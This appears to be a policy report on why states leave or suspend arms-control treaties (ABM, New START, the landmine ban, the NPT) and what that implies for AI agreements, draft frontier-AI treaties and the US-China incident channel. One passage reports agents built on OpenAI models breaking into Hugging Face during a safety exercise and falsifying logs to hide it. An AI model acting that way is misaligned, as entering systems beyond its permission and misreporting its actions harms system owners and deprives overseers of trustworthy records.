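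Russia called the American decision to withdraw a mistake but said it did not endanger Russian security, and the two countries signed a new agreement on reducing warheads before the withdrawal took effect. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier treaty that had never entered into force and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. A more serious response came in 2018, when President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

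The withdrawal clause has never stopped a determined state. At best it gives the other members a few months' notice and a public explanation, which they can use to bargain, as the United States did with North Korea in 1993.

### Russia suspends New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Russia could have left with three months' notice. Instead, Putin announced without warning in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, which the treaty did not provide for. Finke notes that Russia accused the United States of breaking the treaty. Putin also blamed American support for Ukraine.

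The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, over the next few months, it stopped giving Russia data on its nuclear forces and cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the limit on warheads, but by then neither could send inspectors to check.

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two countries had not agreed to this when the treaty expired.

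A government may prefer suspending a treaty to withdrawing from it, because it can escape inspections at once and later return without ratifying the treaty again. The other side then has to decide whether to treat the suspension as a breach or a pause.

### Five neighbours of Russia leave the landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. No member left for 26 years after the treaty took effect in 1999. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice within eight weeks that they would leave. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

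All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine there, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The war also suggested that mines still worked. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, credits dense minefields with helping Russia blunt the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023 along a fortified line of more than 800 kilometres. The Baltic states are now building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep, and plan to lay antipersonnel mines in it if fighting starts.

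The treaty requires a departing state to explain itself fully, and the United Nations published all five explanations:

- Estonia described its decision as a limited response to an existential threat, in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), and expected mines to help hold up an invading army.
- Latvia had kept the rules for 20 years and finished destroying its stocks in 2010. According to the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), it had since concluded that no other weapon could replace mines.
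- Lithuania pointed out that membership had not protected Ukraine from Russian mines, as the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) records.
- Finland wanted to be ready for a long, large-scale war, according to the United Nations' *Finland* (2025).
- Poland wrote that an enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry" that its own restraint created. This appears in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025).

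None of the five accused another member of breaking the ban. They were worried mainly about Russia, which was not a party, and Poland (2025) had told the other members in June that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". Better verification or tougher penalties inside the treaty would therefore not have kept them in. Disarmament had been one-sided ever since these countries joined, but they had come to think a war with Russia was more likely.

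The five also coordinated their decisions. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal in a joint statement on 18 March 2025, and Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. Estonia's parliament passed the necessary law on 4 June, and its president approved it nine days later (Estonia, 2025). The three Baltic states gave notice on the same day, 27 June. Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15 to leave, and Bereziuk, in *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, reports that the defence minister called the exit a joint initiative with the Baltic states and Finland.

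The five governments' withdrawals look more like one shared decision than a chain in which each exit prompted the next. Researchers have looked for such chains in the wider data on withdrawals. Leaving together probably also made withdrawal easier, since no government had to face the criticism alone.

### A rule that gave states a reason to leave early

Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the departing state is in an armed conflict at that point, when the conflict ends. If Russia had attacked Estonia on 26 December 2025, a day before Estonia's withdrawal was due to take effect, the ban would have applied to Estonia for the whole war.

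The rule makes sense for a treaty about weapons of war, because a ban that states could drop when fighting began would protect very few people. But it also makes waiting risky for a government that fears an invasion. With an ordinary exit clause, that government could stay in until the danger was close, but here it has to leave at least six months before the war starts, without knowing when that will be.

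ICDS argues that the five countries had seen Ukraine caught by the wartime rule and left while they lawfully could. None of the five cited the rule in its notice, so ICDS is inferring their motives, but the timing fits. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule and a twelve-month notice period, and no member has left it. However, no state with nuclear weapons has joined it, so the rule has not faced a comparable test.

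### Ukraine tries to suspend the ban

Ukraine, which ratified the landmine ban in 2005, could not leave it during the war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations in a single sentence that it had decided to suspend the treaty's operation.

Human Rights Watch describes a draft Ukrainian law that set out the legal argument for leaving the ban. Ukraine relied on the rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties about a fundamental change of circumstances. When it joined the ban, it had security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States under the 1994 Budapest Memorandum. It therefore claimed that it could not have foreseen a Russian invasion, and that the invasion had removed an essential basis of its consent.

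Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign that pressed for the ban, gives several reasons why this argument fails:

- The ban applies "under any circumstances", and the treaty allows no reservations.
- Ukraine may not have expected this war, but it could have foreseen that it might one day fight some war, which is the situation the treaty was written for.
- Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves the effects of an outbreak of hostilities outside that convention's rules, so Article 62 does not cover them.

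ICDS is more sympathetic to Ukraine's position and thinks general international law might permit a suspension in principle, but finds this argument hard to sustain. The rule against leaving in wartime would mean very little if a state at war could suspend the treaty instead.

In April 2026 a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, defended the suspension on different grounds. He cited the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and said that the Baltic states, Poland and Finland had taken similar steps. Their exits made Ukraine's suspension easier to defend politically, even though the exits were lawful and the suspension probably was not.

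The other members objected but imposed no penalties. Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia sent formal objections to the United Nations. At the annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, the members affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension and invited Ukraine to "sustain a cooperative dialogue", according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Ukraine was making and using new antipersonnel mines, including some delivered by drone.

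The wartime rule therefore kept Ukraine legally bound but did not change what its army did. An AI treaty that barred members from leaving during a crisis could easily have the same result if a government believed its survival was at stake.

### What was left of the landmine ban

The December meeting also noted the five withdrawals "with regret" and called them a setback. All five states were still members and took part. New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American countries, complained that the text was too weak. Other delegations acknowledged the five countries' security concerns. Canada, which has troops in Latvia, regretted the exits but blamed Russia for them. The members had no legal basis for going further, because the five had followed the exit clause.

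The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before the exits. By November 2026, five states had left and Lebanon had joined, bringing the total to 162. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that Lebanon had for years cited its security situation as an obstacle to joining, yet it joined during an armed conflict. Military threats do not push every state the same way. Lebanon says it has never produced mines, and the mines in its soil endanger its people, so it had less to give up than Finland or Poland and more to gain from help with clearance.

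Even so, the five departures could add millions of mines to the world's stockpiles. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and Finland intends to make a million from 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Members have destroyed more than 55 million since the treaty began, so Poland's planned mines alone would replace about a quarter of those destroyed.

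The exits cannot explain the rise in casualties in 2025, when mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people. The first three exits took effect only in the last week of that year. The National attributes the increase mainly to new mines in Myanmar and to refugees returning to contaminated land in Syria. Neither country is a member of the treaty.

### Why some treaties ended and others carried on

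The two treaties between Washington and Moscow could not survive a breakdown in relations, since neither country had a reason to limit its weapons alone. The naval treaty had five members, but it set ratios between rival fleets, and Britain and the United States would not have kept to their limits while Japan built freely. Its negotiators recognised this and wrote that if one member gave notice to leave, the treaty would end for all five.

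The landmine ban survived the loss of five members because it had never depended on them or on any great power. China, Russia and the United States never joined. Most members had also joined to protect civilians, which they can still do at home whatever Poland does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's departure because its other members still did not want one another to acquire nuclear weapons. In both cases, the treaty stopped covering the states that most wanted the weapon.

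However many members it had, a limit on frontier AI would be closer to the naval treaty than to either of these.

### Why has almost nobody left the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has around 190 members and has been in force since 1970. North Korea is the only state that has announced it was leaving. This record is the best evidence that a treaty about a decisive military technology can last.

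Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up very little by joining, which partly explains why they have stayed. They had no plans for nuclear weapons and could not have built them, so the treaty is shallow for them in the sense that Downs and colleagues describe. The states that most wanted to keep the option of building them, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined. But this does not explain why several countries that could build a bomb, such as Japan, Germany and South Korea, have stayed in for decades.

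Of the states that have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Korea is the hardest to explain by a lack of interest in nuclear weapons. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and joined the treaty in 1975 under American pressure. North Korea has since left the treaty and tested nuclear weapons, and most South Koreans regularly tell pollsters that they want their country to have its own. South Korea has still not left, so sharing a border with a nuclear-armed non-party is not enough to make a state leave.

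American protection is one obvious reason South Korea has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Poland, Finland and the Baltic states also have that protection, through NATO, and still left the landmine ban. The difference may lie in the consequences of leaving. The United States had never joined the landmine ban, and in December 2025 it loosened its own limits on using mines, so it was unlikely to punish allies for making them. If South Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would risk its alliance with the United States, its foreign trade and the imported fuel for its reactors.

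Withdrawal is also a poor strategy for a state that wants a bomb but doesn't have one, because giving notice reveals its intention while its enemies can still stop it. Iraq and Libya instead stayed in the treaty and pursued weapons secretly. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors but did not give notice of withdrawal. States have therefore broken the treaty more often than they have left it.

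None of these explanations is sufficient on its own, but the last two both involve powerful states that want the treaty to survive and will punish others for leaving it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, including the United States, Russia and China, keep them, so these countries benefit from everyone else's restraint while giving up little. The United States and China might likewise support an AI treaty's rules for other countries. The treaty could not count on their support for a limit on their own frontier developers, because the states with the most power to enforce the limit would also gain the most from escaping it.

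## What has happened to the coalitions formed around AI?

No government has yet been able to leave an AI treaty, because the only binding one has not entered into force. So far, researchers can study only which states have joined AI agreements, which have stayed out, and what states conceded to persuade others to join.

### A treaty with one party

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

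The convention requires governments to make sure that AI respects principles such as equality, privacy and accountability, but it sets no limit on how powerful an AI system may be. People must be able to find out that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone affected by an AI system's decision must be able to get enough information to challenge it.

The convention has broad exemptions. It does not apply to national defence, and members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret military training run could be exempt on all three grounds.

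The main dispute in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty was whether it should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a state opted to include companies, while the European Union wanted it to cover both. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the way the treaty deals with public bodies and companies partly to states having negotiated it within the Council of Europe.

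Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from all other companies' AI activities, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies directly or take "other appropriate measures".

Suppose a bank uses AI to reject loan applications. In a country that chose the first option, the bank would have to meet the convention's standards on information and complaints. A country that chose the second might give banks a voluntary code and argue that this was enough. The European Union and Norway chose the first option in their declarations and Ukraine chose the second, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database.

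The parties themselves would judge whether a voluntary code was enough. Their representatives will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can hold public hearings, review how parties carry out the convention and make recommendations, but cannot impose penalties. The Council of Europe's European Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments, but it rules on a different convention. A party that disliked the recommendations could ignore them, or leave with about three months' notice.

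### Who has signed and who has ratified

According to Overheid.nl, 20 states and the European Union had signed the convention by 23 October 2026. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member state. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those three ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

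The convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Nobody had ratified it by November 2025, so reports on some websites that it took effect that month are wrong.

The slow start may not mean much. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime had the same condition for entry into force and was also open to countries outside Europe. It took effect 31 months after opening for signature, a point the AI convention will not reach until April 2027. The United States ratified the cybercrime convention almost five years after signing it.

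The one ratification changed little, which is a better reason for doubt. The European Union declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, a law it had adopted three months before signing the convention. The convention is shallow for the European Union, in the sense used in the first section, because the Union has mostly promised to keep doing what its own law already required.

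The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but the Trump administration has not ratified. Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay have also signed. Six other non-members of the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations but had not signed by October: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed.

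The choice over private companies made it easier for the United States to sign. In return, the supporters of full coverage have so far received a signature that only obliges the United States not to defeat the treaty's purpose. If they had insisted on tougher terms, they might have lost that signature, but probably little else.

### Summit declarations without penalties

Most AI agreements are declarations that governments endorse at summits. They create no legal duties, so a state that endorses one and then ignores it risks only criticism.

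| Declaration | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 states and the European Union | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | No | Yes |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |
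| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 states | Yes | Yes |

The Paris declaration called for AI to be open, inclusive, safe and sustainable. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Removing everything that sounded like regulation might have won over the United States, but it would have strengthened the British objection.

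The military meetings lost support as their texts became more specific. The A Coruña declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing and risk assessment. It also asked states to share information about their oversight, but only where consistent with national security. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while adversaries go ahead.

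Tension between the United States and its European allies also made some delegations reluctant to sign in A Coruña, so the fall from about 60 states to 35 doesn't reflect only opposition to the principles. Some governments may have hesitated to endorse a text on military policy that Washington had rejected.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

For more than a decade, countries have held talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human control. The convention has 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

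António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is more states than belong to the weapons convention, but General Assembly resolutions aren't binding.

The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

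*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of changes matches the outcome in the news reports.

| When | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
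| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| About 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2 a.m. version, and both were gone from the text by 3.30. Its delegation reportedly told others that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no change to the substance of the text could have won Russia's agreement that night.

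A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. But the experts also work by consensus, and the convention's members would have to agree again before adopting a protocol. Russia and the United States can therefore block binding rules at either stage.

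Blocking the talks kept these states free of new rules and also stopped other states from using the convention to agree on rules among themselves. Russia could have stayed out of a new protocol without blocking it, because the protocol would have bound only the states that accepted it. A state might still withhold consensus if it expected the rules to become a standard by which everyone judged its weapons.

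The consensus rule also makes agreement unlikely when there are many members, even if each usually cooperates. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be only 28%. In reality, a few military powers are much more likely to object than the rest, so the main difficulty is persuading them.

Supporters of binding rules could move the negotiations elsewhere. Campaigners for the landmine ban did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same weapons convention failed to produce a complete ban. They got a strong treaty, but without China, Russia or the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could commit about 100 countries not to use them, but the leading producers probably wouldn't join.

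### Who should oversee AI?

In September 2026 about 20 governments, roughly a tenth of the UN's 193 members, issued a statement in favour of an international institution for AI. Sources differ on the exact number. At the Security Council, the United States rejected central control of AI, as it had there a year earlier. Other states could create an institution without American consent, but it would have no authority over the United States.

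China has been building a separate group of partners. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Eleven days earlier, Guterres called for a global system of governance at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats that summer's meetings as a sign that the US and China were moving apart.

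A smaller country could find it easier to stay outside a coalition led by the United States or China if it had a partnership with the other. Neither coalition could limit frontier AI on its own, because doing so requires both powers.

AI companies reached a voluntary accord of their own that autumn. Companies can change their practices faster than governments can ratify a treaty, but a voluntary promise lasts only as long as each company wants to keep it. It also gives a government no assurance about companies in a rival country that haven't made the promise.

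President Trump's statements gave other governments little idea of what the United States might accept. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than three weeks later he announced a government task force on the technology. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

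These statements can be reconciled, because a president can worry about AI and still oppose any rule that might end his country's lead. But a government deciding whether to make concessions to Washington would want to know which guardrails he had in mind, and he did not specify them in any of these remarks.

Britain has become more ambitious since Paris. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

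The G20 is a promising forum because it includes both the United States and China and has far fewer members than the UN. However, it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Independent checks are likely to be the hardest part of the compact for both countries to accept, since China is wary of outside inspection and the United States has rejected central control. If Britain drops the checks to get both countries to agree, the compact may add little to earlier declarations.

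### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than either has with the larger groups, though from a low starting point. President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI risk, and officials met in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap.

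In November 2024 the United States and China nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The incoming Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Chinese commentators instead credit China's progress in the AI race, and especially its 28 partnerships, with making the United States want the September summit.

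At that summit in Washington, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They did not sign a formal AI agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

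The channel still needs a good deal of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains the main steps:

1. Each government would need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Technical staff would probably have to run the channel, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes.

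Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the United States or China without permission. This has already happened on a smaller scale. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If similar agents entered a Chinese hospital's network, a quick message from Washington could persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack.

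Both countries gain from avoiding a mistaken retaliation, so each has a reason to use the channel even without a penalty for staying silent. For the same reason, it was easy for countries to promise to notify each other of nuclear accidents. But a report about an AI incident could reveal how capable a secret model is or how its safeguards failed. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

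### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

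These descriptions differ greatly. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second, because one strike is hardly a major operation. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes Xi's position more broadly, saying he called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remained under human control.

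Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Geneva talks ended without a commitment to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The American position is consistent if the United States accepts the principle of human control but wants to decide for itself what it requires. That position also means the Shenzhen agreement gives other countries little protection from the weapons they had been trying to regulate.

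The two countries were still competing as hard as before. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and discussed AI safety. In 2024, Chinese officials had used the AI talks to argue about export controls. The 2026 talks continued despite a new round of controls, which is modest evidence that both governments now value the talks for their own sake.

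### Why would a state refuse a text without penalties?

Some states have refused to endorse AI declarations that carried no penalties. The United States refused the Paris declaration, and 50 of the 85 states in A Coruña refused the one on military AI. Fear of penalties therefore cannot have been the only obstacle to agreement.

Governments considered the two declarations of February 2026 within about two weeks of each other, and neither was binding. More than 80 states, including the United States and China, supported the New Delhi text, which contained no concrete commitments. The A Coruña text made more specific recommendations about military forces, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it. Both countries had the same governments throughout, so a change of leadership cannot explain the difference.

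The comparison doesn't show whether specific wording or the military subject deterred governments. A vague declaration about weapons might have drawn more support in A Coruña, and New Delhi might have lost support with a detailed declaration about companies. In either case, governments stayed out because of the commitments in the text or its subject, and removing penalties would not have helped.

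A reasonable objection to this conclusion is that a state might reject a non-binding text because it fears eventual enforcement. Governments know that a principle they endorse this year may appear in a treaty a few years later. This explanation fits the struggle over the word "negotiate" in Geneva well, because the text under discussion had no penalties and the experts had not yet written any rules. It fits Britain's refusal in Paris less well, because Britain had wanted more detail on governance and security.

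Domestic politics also affects whether countries stay committed. The Biden administration signed the Framework Convention and endorsed the military declaration in Seoul. Its successor has not ratified the convention, although the convention has not changed since the signing, and rejected the follow-up to the Seoul declaration.

For negotiators, the practical lesson is to find out why a state is holding back before offering it weaker enforcement.

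### The case for calling these first steps

Supporters of the present efforts can argue that this test is too harsh for such new agreements. States often begin with principles and meetings and add obligations later, as they did with the ozone layer. On this view, the Framework Convention's Conference of the Parties could gradually expect more of its members, and the Geneva mandate at least gives experts a text to work on and a 2028 deadline.

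Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a small agreement between the two countries could do more to prevent a disaster than a declaration with 80 signatures. If both accepted a rule, they could press other countries to follow it.

The channel between them could produce some of what a later treaty would need. A government can't report incidents to a rival until its own companies report to it, and agreeing on a threshold for reporting would be a small start on shared definitions. If the exchange of testing methods goes ahead, each side would also learn how the other decides whether a model is dangerous. Common tests would give both governments some of the same evidence, though they would not end disagreement about risk.

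Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for establishing a habit of talking before an emergency happens. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, is less hopeful. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be near the most the US-China relationship can support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But he also thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

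The history of nuclear weapons partly supports both views. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the partial test ban less than two months later, although they had been negotiating over tests for years. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If AI follows the same course, incident reports and a few narrow bans could come soon, while limits on the most powerful systems might take most of a decade, and the technology would be very different by then.

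## Can an AI treaty be written to survive a departure?

Governments have not negotiated a treaty limiting frontier AI, but researchers have drafted terms for one, including rules for withdrawal. One way to test these drafts is to imagine that the United States or China gives notice that it will withdraw after a treaty has worked for three years. The outcome would depend on who holds the chips, who can still inspect them and how much time the other members have to respond.

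### A draft that makes leaving expensive

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the MIRI Technical Governance Team. It has fifteen articles and is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and supervise those above 10^22. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

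Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to complete a training run of the banned size, so the rule would affect few private owners. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. It would normally approve sales to members and refuse them to everyone else.

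A state that joined could keep buying chips and running existing AI models. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes offering members shared computing clusters for socially useful work and having richer members help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders' chips would wear out or become obsolete, so the disadvantage of staying out would grow each year.

The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the nuclear treaties, but it would have to do three things:

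- give 12 months' notice;
- help the other members confirm during that year that it would be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards;
- permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or send them abroad to a custodian that the treaty's governing council approved.

A state that left would still face "protective actions" under the draft if it worked towards superintelligence. Members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. They could go on to sabotage its computers, seize its hardware or, as a last resort, bomb it.

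Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the dismantling rule goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties, and they describe the numbers in their draft as guesses. One drafter has little confidence in the withdrawal terms, on which the team has no particular expertise, and expects governments to negotiate them at length. The drafter puts more weight on the general situation, arguing that if world leaders feared superintelligence, a state outside the treaty would either have no AI chips or risk sabotage for using them, so leaving would not be very attractive.

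### The day a founding member gives notice

If the United States gave notice under these terms, all its chips would still be running that day. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of the banned size in under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. The year's notice is safe only if inspectors stay in the data centres until the chips are gone. The article sets no deadlines within the year, so a departing state could leave its largest clusters until last.

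The United States would also keep its seat on the Executive Council, which governs the treaty by consensus and starts with only two members, the United States and China. It could therefore veto a surprise inspection of a suspicious site and reject every proposal for who should take custody of its chips. *Article XV*, a version of the clause on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets an international agency decide who takes custody. This is better, provided the departing state doesn't control the agency.

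Once the United States had left, China would be the Council's only member unless others had joined. China could then amend the treaty by itself and would have to pay for the whole inspectorate. America's allies would be unlikely to accept Chinese control of their AI industries, so many would probably leave too.

Force is least credible against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including air strikes on Iraq and Iran, a cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and sanctions on North Korea. None of those countries could retaliate on the scale that the United States or China could, and the sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The draft treaty obliges members not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a state that has left is no longer bound by that promise.

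Refusing to sell chips would work well against a departing state that imports all its hardware. But the remaining members could stop the United States from replacing its chips only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea sided with China against it. That would be especially awkward for Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues also expect Taiwan to follow the treaty through side arrangements, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without necessarily signing it.

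The drafters did plan for smaller states that might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The Council would have to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer would withdraw. It could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips to prevent stockpiling. These rules should help the treaty survive the loss of most members, but it still needs the states that control the chips to stay together.

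An unlimited term would not stop a member from leaving. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 with no end date. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits.

### A five-year treaty with an easy exit

Finke proposes a shorter agreement between China and the members of NATO, with a cap on training compute as its main rule. During the first five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. The ozone treaties also started with research and settled the details later, but Finke would apply limits from the first day.

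A member could leave because of extraordinary events after four months' notice, without having to dismantle anything. Four months is also the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, although the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months. A member that gave notice when an outsider started building could therefore resume larger training runs about when the outsider was ready to begin its own.

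This works only if members notice the construction immediately. If they took two months to find it, they would still be under the cap for two months after the outsider was ready. Finke points out that faster building methods would cause the same problem. Close monitoring of chip sales could give members earlier warning.

If the United States gave notice under this treaty, it could resume unrestricted training four months later. China could give notice on the same day and resume training at the same time. The cap would be gone, but neither country would have destroyed any of the chips it needed to compete.

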